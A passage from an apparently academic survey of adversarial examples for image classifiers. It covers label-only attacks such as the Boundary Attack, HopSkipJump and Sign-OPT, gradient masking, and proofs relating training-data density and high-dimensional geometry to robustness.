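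In the circle example, a binary search from (1, 4) towards the original input at (1, 0) ends at (1, 1.73), although the boundary point (2, 0) is closer to the input. To find a closer point, the attack has to move along the boundary.

### The Boundary Attack

Brendel, Rauber and Bethge's method, the Boundary Attack, moves by trial and error:

1. Take a small random step sideways, to a point that is as far from the original image as the current one.
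2. Query the label. If it is correct, discard the step and draw another.
3. If it is wrong, take a small step towards the original and query again. Keep the new point if the label is still wrong.
4. Adjust both step lengths and repeat.

Suppose the attack has reached (1, 1.74), just outside the circle. A sideways step to (0.7, 1.71) lands inside the circle, so the attack rejects it. A step to (1.3, 1.71) stays outside, so the attack then moves 5 per cent closer to the original, to (1.29, 1.63), which is also outside. The distance to the original has fallen from 1.74 to 1.65.

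The attack also uses the label to adjust its step lengths. Near a flat boundary, about half of all sideways steps should keep the wrong label. If far fewer do, the boundary curves noticeably over the length of a step, so the attack shortens the sideways steps. The search ends when the step towards the original is close to zero.

The Boundary Attack's final perturbations were about as small as those of gradient attacks. Converted to L2 distances, the median on CIFAR-10 was about 0.13, against 0.13 for DeepFool and 0.15 for the Carlini and Wagner attack. On MNIST it was 1.68, against 1.31 for Carlini and Wagner. However, on an ImageNet network, the Boundary Attack used 1.2 million forward passes per image, while the Carlini and Wagner attack used 16,000 forward and 16,000 backward passes. The Boundary Attack needed far fewer passes if the perturbation only had to be imperceptible.

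The two searches stop at similar distances, although they approach the boundary from opposite sides and only one uses gradients. Neither distance is certain to be the minimum, but the agreement makes it unlikely that the boundary only appears close because one search follows gradients. The walk is also hard to reconcile with Szegedy and colleagues' conjecture about rare pockets, because a walk that starts from noise and takes small steps through misclassified images could hardly reach an isolated pocket beside the original image.

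### Estimating the normal from labels

Rejected steps contain information too, since each one reveals a direction that leads back to the correct class. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, use every label to estimate the boundary's normal, the direction at right angles to it. Let z be a point on the boundary, u₁ to u_B random directions of length 1, and r a small radius. Let φ be +1 where the network's answer is wrong and −1 where it is correct. The estimate is

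(1/B) × the sum over i of φ(z + r·uᵢ) uᵢ.

The attack keeps each direction that leads to a wrong answer, reverses each one that leads to a correct answer, and takes the average. Suppose the boundary is a horizontal line with the wrong class above it. The attack keeps the direction (0.6, 0.8), which points upwards, and reverses (0.8, −0.6), which points downwards, to get (−0.8, 0.6). Their average is (−0.1, 0.7), only 8 degrees from vertical.

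The same reasoning holds for a flat boundary in any number of dimensions. Write n for the true normal, with length 1 and pointing into the wrong class, and split each random direction into a part along n and a part v that runs parallel to the boundary: u = a·n + v. Moving parallel to a flat boundary never changes the label, so φ is simply the sign of a, and

φ·u = |a|·n + φ·v.

The first term always points along n. The second averages to zero, because v and −v are equally likely for any given a. So with enough queries, the average points along the normal. On a curved boundary, some directions almost parallel to it get a misleading label, but Chen and colleagues prove that the resulting bias in the estimated direction vanishes as r shrinks.

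Convergence is slow in high dimensions, where a random direction is almost parallel to the boundary and |a| is tiny. Ma, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors*, calculated the accuracy of a closely related estimate that uses random directions at right angles to one another. With q queries in d dimensions, the expected cosine of the angle between the estimate and the truth is close to √(2q/(πd)) when d is large. For 200 queries, this is about 0.20 on a CIFAR-10 image, an error of about 78 degrees, and 0.03 on a 224 by 224 pixel ImageNet photograph, an error of 88 degrees. Even with 3,072 queries on a CIFAR-10 image, one for every dimension, the cosine would only reach 0.80, because a label gives the sign of a but not its size.

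An estimate of the boundary's normal that is 78 degrees off is still useful, because a step along it goes some way into the wrong class, which leaves room for a move towards the original image. *Curvature Dynamic Black-box Attack* (2025) likewise reports that the estimated normal differs greatly from the true one, because the attack makes far fewer queries than there are dimensions, but that the attack still shortens perturbations efficiently.

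### HopSkipJump

Chen and colleagues' attack, HopSkipJump, repeats three operations:

1. Run a binary search between the current point and the original image, and stop just on the wrong side of the boundary.
2. Estimate the normal there from random probes, 100 in the first round and gradually more in later ones.
3. Step along the estimated normal into the wrong class. The first trial step is as long as the current distance divided by the square root of the round number, and the attack halves it until the answer is wrong.

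If the normals were exact, the distances in the circle example would fall from 1.73 to 1.49, then 1.34, then 1.24 in the first three rounds.

The binary search has to be very precise because a probe of radius r typically moves only about r/√d towards or away from the boundary. If z is farther from the boundary than that, nearly all the labels agree and their average reveals little. For a CIFAR-10 image, the required precision takes about 18 halvings, far fewer than the 100 probes. HopSkipJump also subtracts the average label from each label, which reduces the noise when one answer is more common than the other.

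Chen and colleagues compared the two attacks on ResNets, a common design of image network. These are the median L2 distances after a given number of queries:

| Queries per image | Boundary Attack, CIFAR-10 | HopSkipJump, CIFAR-10 | Boundary Attack, ImageNet | HopSkipJump, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.78 | 0.56 | 36.86 | 9.75 |
| 5,000 | 2.34 | 0.21 | 31.95 | 2.30 |
| 20,000 | 0.27 | 0.13 | 2.71 | 0.84 |

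On both collections, HopSkipJump got closer with 5,000 queries than the Boundary Attack did with 20,000.

### Sign-OPT

Another way to shorten the perturbation is to search over directions from the original image. Let g(θ) be the distance to the boundary in direction θ. The boundary distance is the smallest value of g over all directions. An earlier attack, OPT, minimised g by measuring it in many slightly different directions, but each measurement took a binary search of tens of queries. *Sign-OPT* (Cheng, Singh and colleagues, 2019) replaced each measurement with a single query, which checks the label at the old distance in the new direction. If the model misclassifies that point, the boundary is closer in the new direction; otherwise it is farther away.

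In the circle example, the boundary is 1.73 straight up from (1, 0). Moving the same distance in a direction tilted slightly to the right leads to (1.17, 1.72). This point is outside the circle, so the boundary is closer in the tilted direction, but one query does not measure how much closer. Sign-OPT combines 200 such query results into the same kind of label-weighted average that HopSkipJump uses, adjusts the direction, and only then measures the new distance with a binary search.

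On a CIFAR-10 network, Sign-OPT reached an average L2 distance of 0.26 with 4,000 queries, against 0.77 for OPT and 3.12 for the Boundary Attack. With 12,000 queries it reached 0.13, while the Carlini and Wagner attack reached 0.25 with full access to the weights. On ImageNet, Sign-OPT needed 160,000 queries to reach 1.21, against 1.51 for Carlini and Wagner. Cheng and colleagues found Sign-OPT and HopSkipJump about equally efficient, though HopSkipJump was slightly faster at first and Sign-OPT sometimes ended with a smaller perturbation.

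### Fitting the boundary with gradients

An attacker who does have the weights can combine the reverse strategy with gradients. Brendel, Rauber and colleagues (2019), in *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation*, start from the nearest image in the data set that the network assigns to another class, and reach the boundary with at most ten steps of binary search. There, one gradient of the logit difference gives the normal that HopSkipJump needs hundreds of queries to estimate badly. At each point p, the attack then chooses a step s by solving a small problem:

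minimise ‖p + s − x‖ subject to: lead at p + (gradient of the lead)·s = 0, ‖s‖ ≤ R, and every value of p + s lies between 0 and 1.

The first condition puts the new point on the flat approximation of the boundary. The limit R keeps the step within the region where that approximation is reasonable. The objective can use any of the four norms. Unlike the Carlini and Wagner attack, this attack needs no constant to balance the size of the perturbation against misclassification.

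At (1, 1.73) in the circle example, the flat approximation is the tangent to the circle. If R allows, the attack moves to the point on the tangent nearest the original, (1.75, 1.30), which is 1.50 from the original. Fitting a new line at each new point reduces this distance to 1.20 and then 1.06.

In L2, the attack came close to its final result after 10 to 20 queries, while the Carlini and Wagner attack often needed several hundred. How much it improved on the other attacks' results varied widely. On Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained MNIST network, its median L2 distance was 1.15, compared with 1.59 for DDN and 3.24 for Carlini and Wagner. With an L-infinity budget of 0.33, it reduced that network's accuracy to 49.1 per cent, compared with 60.1 per cent for PGD. On their CIFAR-10 network, the two attacks were practically tied, at 57.0 and 57.1 per cent.

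### What happens when a defence hides the gradients

Some defences make gradients useless to an attacker but leave the boundary close to the images. This is called gradient masking, and it does not affect attacks that use only labels. In the circle example, multiplying all logits by 100 stalled PGD with cross-entropy but did not change the label of any input, so the Boundary Attack, HopSkipJump and Sign-OPT would take the same steps as before.

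Defensive distillation, an early defence, has a similar effect on the logits. It trains a network with softened probabilities and then removes the softening, which multiplies the logits and makes the cross-entropy gradient vanish. Brendel and colleagues found that FGSM failed on distilled networks but the Boundary Attack succeeded. Its median distances were about 1.8 on MNIST and 0.20 on CIFAR-10, compared with 1.7 and 0.13 on ordinary networks. The boundary was slightly farther away on CIFAR-10, but not nearly enough to explain why FGSM failed.

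With an L-infinity budget of 0.3 and 50,000 queries, HopSkipJump fooled a distilled MNIST network on 99 per cent of images but an adversarially trained one on only 11.0 per cent. A repeated version of FGSM fooled the adversarially trained network on 7.4 per cent. Hidden gradients cannot explain the difference between the two networks, because HopSkipJump used no gradients on either. Chen and colleagues also attacked a random forest, which is made of many decision trees and has no useful gradient, after converting each pixel to black or white. With a conversion threshold of 0.1, HopSkipJump found adversarial examples within an L2 distance of 3 for about 96 per cent of the digits, using 1,000 queries each.

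The 2019 attack by Brendel and colleagues uses gradients, so gradient masking can still mislead it. Staying near the boundary gives it some protection, because gradients tend to be more reliable there. With two classes, for example, both probabilities are one half on the boundary, so the softmax does not flatten the gradient there.

### Where these searches fail

The number of queries needed is the main obstacle for an attacker who sees only labels. In 2019, Google's image-recognition service allowed 1,800 requests a minute. At that rate, 20,000 queries take about 11 minutes, but the 1.2 million that the Boundary Attack needs for one image would take 11 hours. A service can also charge for each query, or block a user who submits thousands of nearly identical images.

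Recent attacks need fewer queries because they use a surrogate, another network whose weights the attacker has. Park, Miller and McLaughlin (2024), in *Hard-label based Small Query Black-box Adversarial Attack*, follow a surrogate's gradients and switch to HopSkipJump's estimate when these stop helping. With budgets of 100 and 250 queries, their attack's success rate was about five times that of the attacks they compared it with. Ma and colleagues add surrogate gradients to the directions that Sign-OPT tests, and their attack outperformed 11 others. Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*, add momentum to the search over directions, and their attack outperformed 13 others. The older methods are still used as baselines, and *Contract And Conquer* (2026) counts HopSkipJump and Sign-OPT among the competitive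 attacks that use only labels.

Randomised outputs disrupt the binary search, because the same point near the boundary can get different labels on different queries. Chen and colleagues ran into this problem when they used HopSkipJump against a defence that takes a majority vote over random points around the input. The attack was unstable until they made its binary search coarser. After that change, the randomness slowed the attack only slightly, and it fooled the defended MNIST classifier on 82 per cent of images within an L-infinity budget of 0.3, using 2,000 queries.

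From a poor starting point, the walk may settle at a crossing that is only locally nearest. Ten runs of the Boundary Attack on one image ended at two different places, though at similar distances. Targeted attacks face a greater risk of this because they must start in the region of one particular class. After 20,000 queries on ImageNet, HopSkipJump's median distance was 10.95 for targeted attacks and 0.84 for untargeted ones. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the harder task and partly to starting from an arbitrary image of the target class.

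They also suggest a defence against the search itself, in which the classifier answers "unknown" whenever its confidence is low. This would put a band of "unknown" answers between the two classes, so an attack that has to query points right beside the boundary might no longer work well.

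## Proofs about how densely training data must cover the input space

Attacks show that the decision boundary lies close to ordinary images, but not why. If gaps between training points are the cause, a dense enough training set should guarantee a robust classifier, and it should be possible to calculate how dense. Several proofs do this for idealised data. The number of examples required ranges from a modest multiple of the usual number to more than anyone could collect, depending on the assumptions about the data and about how a classifier labels the space between training points.

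### The decision axis and the tube

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell call a classifier robust if it is correct throughout a tube of radius ε around each class's manifold. This standard is strict because the attacker may start from any point on a manifold, including points that no data set contains.

The best place for a boundary is the decision axis, the set of points in the input space that are equally far from their two nearest classes. A boundary there stays as far from the data as possible. If two classes lie on parallel lines, for example, the axis is the line halfway between them.

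Let ρ be the smallest distance between the decision axis and the data. If ε is less than ρ, the tubes of radius ε around different classes don't overlap, and a classifier whose boundary is the decision axis withstands every perturbation of size up to ε. So a robust classifier exists whenever the classes are far enough apart, but this doesn't establish how much data is needed to learn one.

### No boundary is best in every norm

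The decision axis depends on the norm, so the best boundary under one norm may not be best under another, even with only two training points. Suppose one class has a point at (0, 0) and the other has a point at (2, 1). The L2 distance between them is 2.24, so the best L2 boundary stays 1.12 away from both. The L-infinity distance is 2, so the best L-infinity boundary stays 1 away from both. The input (1.05, 0.1) is at an L2 distance of about 1.05 from the first point, so the best L2 boundary puts it in the first class. It is at an L-infinity distance of 0.95 from the second point, so the best L-infinity boundary puts it in the second class. No single boundary can therefore be best under both norms.

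Khoury and Hadfield-Menell prove that the conflict can grow with the number of input dimensions, d. Their example has two classes on concentric spheres. With radii 1 and 3, the L2 decision axis is the sphere of radius 2, at a distance of 1 from each class. By their formula, the L-infinity axis comes within an L2 distance of about 0.05 of the inner sphere when d is 3,072, and this distance shrinks in proportion to 1/√d. When they trained networks on such spheres to be robust in L-infinity, L2 attacks became easier as d grew.

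Khoury and Hadfield-Menell use the theorem to explain tests by Schott and colleagues, in which Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, trained for L-infinity robustness, kept only 35 per cent accuracy under L2 attacks. Schott and colleagues called this overfitting to one norm. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell reply that the network did exactly what it was trained to do. The theorem makes that reading plausible but doesn't prove it for digits. Even for the spheres, the conflict between robustness in the two norms is avoidable if one judges a boundary by its closest approach to the data. The smallest L-infinity distance between the two spheres is 2/√d, so no boundary can stay more than 1/√d from both. The sphere of radius 2 achieves this and is also as robust as possible in L2.

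### Why balls around training points miss most of the tube

Adversarial training corrects a network inside a ball of radius ε around each training point. Suppose one class lies along a horizontal line, with training points 2 units apart. Balls of radius 1 around these points cover the whole line. But a point halfway between two training points and 0.5 above the line is 1.12 from both, so it lies outside every ball, and a classifier could be correct in every ball and still misclassify it.

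In high codimension, nearly all of the tube is like this. The volume of a ball in 500 dimensions is concentrated near its surface, with 99.3 per cent of it in the outermost 1 per cent of the radius. Most of a tube of codimension 500 is therefore almost ε away from the manifold, where a training point's ball covers only inputs almost directly above that point. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell bound the share of the tube that n balls can fill by

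π^(k/2) · Γ((d − k)/2 + 1) / Γ(d/2 + 1) · ε^k · n / V,

where k is the dimension of the manifold, V its k-dimensional volume and Γ the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The bound holds for L2 balls, as long as the tube is too narrow to run into itself. For a fixed number of training points, the share falls to zero as the codimension grows.

A nearest-neighbour classifier gives each input the label of the closest training point, so each training point sets the label throughout its Voronoi cell, the set of inputs closer to it than to any other training point. When the training points sample the manifold densely, these cells are narrow along the manifold but extend far off it, so they cover the tube around the manifold without any training points off the manifold.

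To compare the two methods, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell call a training set a δ-cover if every point of the manifold lies within δ of a training point. They model adversarial training as a learner that is always correct within ρ of a training point and may answer anything elsewhere. For any ε below ρ, the following conditions guarantee correct answers throughout the tube:

- For a nearest-neighbour classifier, δ ≤ 2(ρ − ε).
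- For the ball-based learner, δ ≤ ρ − ε.

In the proof, an input in the tube is at most ε from its own manifold, so it is at most ε + δ from a training point of its own class. It is at least 2ρ − ε from any other class. The nearest neighbour therefore has the right label if ε + δ ≤ 2ρ − ε, while the ball-based learner needs ε + δ ≤ ρ.

The number of points in a cover grows as 1/δ^k, so halving the spacing δ multiplies the number of points by about 2^k. For two flat, parallel k-dimensional sheets at a distance of 2, the exact requirements are δ ≤ 2√(1 − ε) for nearest neighbours and δ ≤ √(1 − ε²) for balls. The ball-based learner therefore needs about (2/√(1 + ε))^k times as many points as nearest neighbours, or about 18,000 times as many when k = 20 and ε = 0.5.

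The theorem's weak point is its assumption that a learner may assign any label outside the balls. A real network trained on the balls doesn't assign arbitrary labels just beyond them. The theorem shows how much training data a guarantee requires, but a network may do well without a guarantee.

### Circles and planes

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell tested these predictions on two artificial data sets placed in spaces of increasing dimension. One consists of circles of radius 1 and 3, each with 1,000 random training points. The other consists of two flat squares, 20 units wide and 2 apart, with 450 training points on a grid and test points at the centres of the grid cells. The networks had a single hidden layer of 100 units.

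On the circles, ordinary training gave steadily less robust networks as the codimension rose, although the circles were always densely sampled. Gaps along the manifold can't explain this, so the result supports the idea that extra directions off the manifold make a network more vulnerable. The measured perturbations also pointed off the manifold. At codimension 1, 88 per cent of FGSM perturbations were within 10 degrees of perpendicular to the circle, compared with an expected 11 per cent of random directions. At codimension 10, the figures were 97 and 41 per cent. At codimension 500, 93 per cent of the perturbations were that close to perpendicular, but almost any random direction would be too, as in Stutz and colleagues' experiment.

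On the squares, adversarial training with a budget of 1 still left adversarial examples at smaller budgets, and more of them as the codimension rose. The volume bound predicts difficulty here, because at codimension 500, balls of radius 1 around the training points fill less than 1 per cent of the tube. A nearest-neighbour classifier made no errors at any budget, although with this spacing the exact condition for flat sheets guarantees this only for budgets up to 0.75. The layout probably helped, because if the grids on the two squares line up, as the description implies, the nearest-neighbour boundary lies exactly halfway between the squares.

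When the training set is enlarged to 6,498 points, every point of the squares is within 0.25 of a training point. A network that was correct on all balls of radius 1 around the training points would then withstand any perturbation up to 0.97, whatever the codimension. But the extra points helped mainly in low codimension, and the adversarially trained networks remained less robust than nearest neighbours with 450 points. The networks must therefore have made errors inside the balls, where training was supposed to correct them, so part of the failure comes from training and not from space the balls left uncovered.

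In *Adversarial Training with Voronoi Constraints*, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2019) let the training attack search a point's Voronoi cell instead of a ball. On the squares at codimension 500, this raised accuracy, averaged over all budgets, from 87 to 92 per cent. On MNIST at an L-infinity budget of 0.4, their network was 76.3 per cent accurate, while Mądry and colleagues' network, trained only for budgets up to 0.3, was 2.6 per cent accurate. Averaged over budgets, their network scored 81 per cent and the older one 67 per cent, which rose to 76 per cent when the older method was retrained at 0.4. On CIFAR-10, both methods scored 29 per cent. These tests used only FGSM and a repeated version of it, so stronger attacks might lower all the figures.

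The evidence that nearest-neighbour classifiers are robust on real images is also weaker than it first looks. On MNIST, one kept 78 per cent accuracy on perturbations of size 0.5 that reduced the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' network to zero, but those perturbations were designed to fool the network. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell then built an attack for nearest neighbours, and it succeeded. It moves an image away from neighbours of its own class and towards neighbours of other classes. Some of the resulting images began to look like the other digit, which makes the classifier's answer easier to defend.

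Even with unlimited data, a network can be large enough to classify the data correctly but too small to do so robustly. The decision boundary of a network built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged, consists of flat pieces. Three straight segments can separate concentric circles of radius 1 and 3, but keeping the boundary at least 0.9 from both circles takes at least eight segments, and a distance of 0.99 takes at least 23. For spheres, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell prove that the number of pieces a nearly optimal boundary needs grows exponentially with the dimension.

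### Counting points in a cube

A 20-dimensional cube with sides of length 1 can stand in for the images of one CIFAR-10 class, whose dimension is about 20 by Salvatore and colleagues' higher estimate. Covering the cube with L-infinity balls of radius 0.1, each centered on a training point, takes 5²⁰ points, or about 9.5 × 10¹³. Each ball is itself a cube with sides of 0.2, so five fit along each side, and no arrangement needs fewer because each ball covers only 0.2²⁰ of the volume. The cover needs almost two billion times as many points as the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10. With 50,000 points, the balls would need a radius of at least 0.29 to cover the cube, while a single ball of radius 0.5 is enough to cover it.

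The result depends heavily on the dimension. With Salvatore and colleagues' lower estimate of 10 dimensions, the cover takes about 9.8 million points. That is more than CIFAR-10 holds, but people have collected that many for other purposes. The manifold of a real class is also not a cube, and a distance of 0.1 along the cube's side has no fixed relation to a change of 0.1 in a pixel.

More importantly, the count assumes that a classifier can label a point reliably only if a training example lies nearby. Suppose the correct label in the cube depends only on whether the first coordinate exceeds 0.5. A linear classifier could learn this rule quite accurately from a few hundred examples and be right almost everywhere, including in vast regions with no training points. A classifier that interpolates well therefore doesn't need training data that covers the cube, and gaps matter only to the extent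 that it interpolates badly across them.

### Separated classes allow a robust classifier

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, prove that a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists whenever the classes are well separated. They call the data r-separated if any two inputs from different classes are at least 2r apart. The classifier computes, for each class i,

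fᵢ(x) = (distance from x to the nearest member of class i) / r,

and chooses the class with the smallest value. A natural input is at distance 0 from its own class and at least 2r from every other. Moving it by less than r leaves it less than r from its own class and more than r from the rest, so the label stays correct. The function also changes gradually, since moving x by some distance changes each fᵢ by at most that distance divided by r.

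To check whether real images meet this condition, Yang and colleagues measured the smallest L-infinity distance between images with different labels. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet is a selection of ImageNet classes. The fourth column shows the largest r that the training images allow, which is half the value in the second column.

| Data set | Smallest distance between training images of different classes | Smallest distance from a test image to a training image of another class | Largest r | Usual budget |
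|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.369 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.106 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.047 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.090 | 0.005 |

In every case r exceeds the usual budget, and on MNIST it also exceeds the budget of 0.3 that Mądry and colleagues used. The figures leave out a few duplicate or very noisy images, including three of the 73,257 SVHN training images. Earlier proofs that accuracy and robustness must conflict don't apply to data like these. The best-known, by Tsipras and colleagues, uses overlapping classes and budgets of at least 2r.

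Gaps in the training data therefore permit vulnerability but don't force it.

The proof shows that a classifier exists, which is much weaker than showing that it can be learned. The classifier measures the distance to every possible member of each class, including images nobody has photographed. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured samples rather than the full classes, which could be closer together than the samples are. L-infinity distance is also large whenever a single pixel differs a lot, as at least one almost always does between two separate photographs, even of the same object.

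For the same reason, real images are unlikely to satisfy the covering conditions. With ρ at most 0.106 and a budget of 0.031, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's condition for nearest neighbours requires every natural CIFAR-10 image to have a training image that differs from it by no more than 0.15, or about 38 brightness levels, in each of its 3,072 values. A training set that dense would also let nearest neighbours classify every unperturbed image correctly, but nearest neighbours on raw CIFAR-10 pixels mislabels more than half of the test images.

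### Robust classifiers that exist but cannot be learned

In *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, Prach and Lampert (2024) construct a problem in which a robust classifier exists and an accurate one is easy to learn, but no method can learn a robust one from the available data. Each input has d − 1 large features, each either +1 or −1, and one tiny feature. An arbitrary rule assigns a label to each combination of large features, and the sign of the tiny feature always matches that label. A learner can classify every test input correctly using only the tiny feature, but an attacker can set that feature to zero with a tiny perturbation. The learner must then rely on the large features, and it can't infer the labels of combinations it hasn't seen.

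Their construction uses 23 dimensions for a training set of 50,000. The large features have about 4.2 million combinations, of which the training set contains at most 1.2 per cent. A learner can do no better than chance on the rest, so its robust accuracy is at most about 51 per cent on average over the possible rules. A classifier that uses the correct rule is robust to any perturbation smaller than 1.

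In this construction, the gaps between training points do cause the classifier to fail, because the labels around a gap don't help predict the label inside it. Natural images are different, since a car photographed from an angle between two familiar ones is still a car. But like real data, the construction has a faint feature that predicts the class, and ordinary training favors using it.

Prach and Lampert also prove an upper limit on the data needed. If inputs lie in a d-dimensional unit cube and some classifier is robust to L-infinity perturbations up to δ, then 37 · ⌈1/δ⌉^d random examples are enough for nearest neighbours to reach 99 per cent robust accuracy against perturbations up to δ/2, where ⌈1/δ⌉ is 1/δ rounded up to a whole number. With d = 20 and δ = 0.1, the limit is 3.7 × 10²¹ examples.

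### When robustness needs more data than accuracy

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a model in which robustness requires far less training data. The model has two classes of points in d dimensions, centred at θ and −θ. Each example is its class's centre plus Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ in every coordinate. The vector θ has length √d, or about 1 per coordinate, and σ is at most a small constant times d^(1/4).

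In this model, one training example is enough for 99 per cent ordinary accuracy. For robustness to L-infinity perturbations of size ε, where ε is between ¼·d^(−1/4) and ¼, a number of examples proportional to ε²√d is enough. At the highest noise level, provably no learning algorithm can succeed with fewer than a constant times ε²√d / log d examples. Below that number, the expected robust error is about one half, which a classifier could match by always giving the same answer.

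A single training example can be enough for high ordinary accuracy. In a case with 10,000 coordinates, a centre whose entries are all +1 or −1, and noise with a standard deviation of 5 in each coordinate, a linear classifier can use the one training example as its weights, with the sign reversed if the example came from the second class. Each weight is mostly noise, but the noise largely cancels when the classifier adds up the 10,000 products of weights and inputs. The score favours the correct class by about 10,000 on average, with a standard deviation of about 2,600, so ordinary accuracy exceeds 99.9 per cent.

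An L-infinity attacker can lower the lead by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, and the noise doesn't cancel in that sum. The sum is about 40,700, so changing every coordinate by 0.25 removes the average lead. Averaging 100 examples shrinks the noise in each weight from 5 to 0.5 and the sum to about 10,100, so the attacker then has to change every coordinate by 0.99.

This shortage of data has little to do with uncovered space. The noise spreads the data in every direction, so there is no low-dimensional manifold for a perturbation to leave. In 10,000 dimensions, 100 examples cover practically none of the space, yet they give an almost ideal classifier because the learner only has to estimate one direction. The number of examples needed grows with the square root of the dimension, whereas the number needed to cover the space grows exponentially.

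For some data, robustness doesn't require these extra examples. In a second model, every coordinate is exactly +1 or −1 and matches the class's pattern slightly more often than not. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust. But a classifier that first replaces each coordinate with its sign undoes any perturbation smaller than 1, so a single example is enough. Schmidt and colleagues suspected that MNIST is similar because its pixels are nearly black and white. When they added a fixed thresholding layer to MNIST networks, the networks needed significantly fewer examples to become robust. Thresholding made no significant difference on CIFAR-10, where pixels take many intermediate values.

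The failure to generalise that the Gaussian model predicts occurs on CIFAR-10. An adversarially trained network classified its training images almost perfectly under attack but reached only 47 per cent on attacked test images, against 87 per cent on unperturbed ones. More data raises robust accuracy in experiments, but the learning algorithm also matters. Yang and colleagues added dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, to TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that penalises changes in the output near each image. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under ten steps of PGD rose from 48.6 to 52.3 per cent, and the difference between training and test accuracy under attack fell from 43 to 26 percentage points, although the training images and the gaps between them were the same in both runs. Dropout did not help standard adversarial training, where accuracy under attack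 fell slightly, from 43.5 to 43.1 per cent.

### When more data brings the boundary closer

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell assume that the label of every input is certain. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2017), in *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples*, also study inputs that could belong to either of two classes. Their classifier takes a majority vote among the k nearest training points (k here counts neighbours, not dimensions). If k stays fixed while the training set grows, the distance from any such input to the boundary shrinks to zero.

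Suppose 90 per cent of the examples in some region have label A and the rest have label B. A one-nearest-neighbour classifier predicts B in a small cell around every B example. As the training set grows, so does the number of B examples, and any given input soon has one very close to it. A three-nearest-neighbour classifier predicts B wherever at least two of the three closest examples are B. Such places are rarer, but they also get closer to any given input as the data become denser. Filling the gaps between training points therefore makes these classifiers less robust, although their ordinary accuracy can remain high.

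Using more neighbours solves the problem. If k is at least of the order of √(dn log n), where n is the number of training points, every neighbourhood is large enough for its majority to be reliable. The classifier then becomes as robust as the Bayes-optimal one, which always picks the more probable label. But for a data set the size of CIFAR-10, this formula gives about 41,000 neighbours out of 50,000, before multiplying by the constant in the theorem. Wang and colleagues consider such values too high to use, and leave open whether k has to be this large.

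Where labels are certain, they find that even a small k gives robustness away from the class borders, which agrees with Khoury and Hadfield-Menell. Most photographs in standard collections have a clear label, so the pessimistic theorem applies to a minority at most. Mislabelled images could have a similar local effect, and Yang and colleagues found identical SVHN images with different labels.

For practical use, Wang and colleagues propose deleting training points until any two with different labels are more than a chosen distance apart, then classifying each input by its single nearest remaining neighbour. Deletion widens the gaps but removes isolated points that pull the boundary towards the rest of the data. The method was more robust than ordinary nearest neighbours on an artificial two-dimensional problem with 2,000 training points and on a task with 500 training points and seven measurements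 per point. On 2,000 MNIST images of 1s and 7s, which are sparse data for 784 dimensions, it did slightly worse than the alternatives under small direct attacks and better under large ones.

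## Proofs about gradient training and high-dimensional geometry

In covering arguments, a learner can assign any label far from its training points. Gradient descent limits which labels a network can assign there, because the weights start at random values and the training data determine each step. Several proofs analyze those steps to determine where the decision boundary ends up. Other proofs don't depend on training. They show that, in a space with enough dimensions, any classifier has a boundary near most points if the classes are sufficiently spread out.

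### Small changes that add up

The earliest argument, in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, uses only a linear score w·x with n weights whose average absolute size is m. If an attack changes every input by ε in the direction that raises the score, the score rises by εmn, but the L-infinity size of the change is still ε, however large n is. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 inputs, so with weights of size 1 and ε = 8/255, the score rises by 3,072 × 8/255, or about 96. If the signs of the changes are random instead, most of the contributions cancel, and the typical shift is √3,072 × 8/255, or about 1.7.

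This difference explains why networks tolerate noise but fail under an attack of the same size, and why training on noise hardly helps. Training with random changes of +ε or −ε to every pixel lowered FGSM's success rate on MNIST only from 89.4 to 86.2 per cent, while training on FGSM examples lowered it to 17.9 per cent.

Linearity may also explain why perturbations transfer. If networks trained on different samples learn similar weights, a perturbation aligned with one network's weights is nearly aligned with the other's. When a deep network and a linear classifier both misclassified an adversarial example made for the deep network, they chose the same wrong class 84.6 per cent of the time.

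A shift of 96 changes the predicted class only if it exceeds the lead it has to overcome. Tanay and Griffin object that the lead also grows with the number of pixels. They illustrate this with artificial images of 100 by 100 pixels, in which the left half is random noise and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. A linear classifier learned weights near 0 on the left and near 1 on the right. With weights of exactly 0 and 1, a budget of 8/255 shifts the score by about 157, but the lead is 2,500. An attack reaches the boundary only when the right half is mid-grey, and a person couldn't name the class of that image either. In their test with enlarged digits, the L2 perturbation that fooled the classifier on 99 per cent of images rose from 4.6 to 31, roughly in proportion to the side length of the image, so the typical change per pixel stayed at about 0.16.

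Real networks are also less linear than the argument requires. A ReLU network consists of many linear pieces, and under the strictest version of the argument, an image and its FGSM example lie on the same piece. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that they lie on different pieces, and that the slope changes more often in the FGSM direction than in a random one. The strict version is therefore wrong, although a score can still fall steadily across many pieces.

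High dimension alone does not bring a linear boundary close to the data. Extra pixels can raise the lead and the sum of the absolute weights by the same factor, which leaves the L-infinity distance unchanged. The distance shrinks when some weights add to the sum without adding to the lead, as the noisy weights did in Schmidt and colleagues' Gaussian model. Explaining why a boundary is close therefore requires identifying a source of such weights.

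### Tilting along directions with little variation

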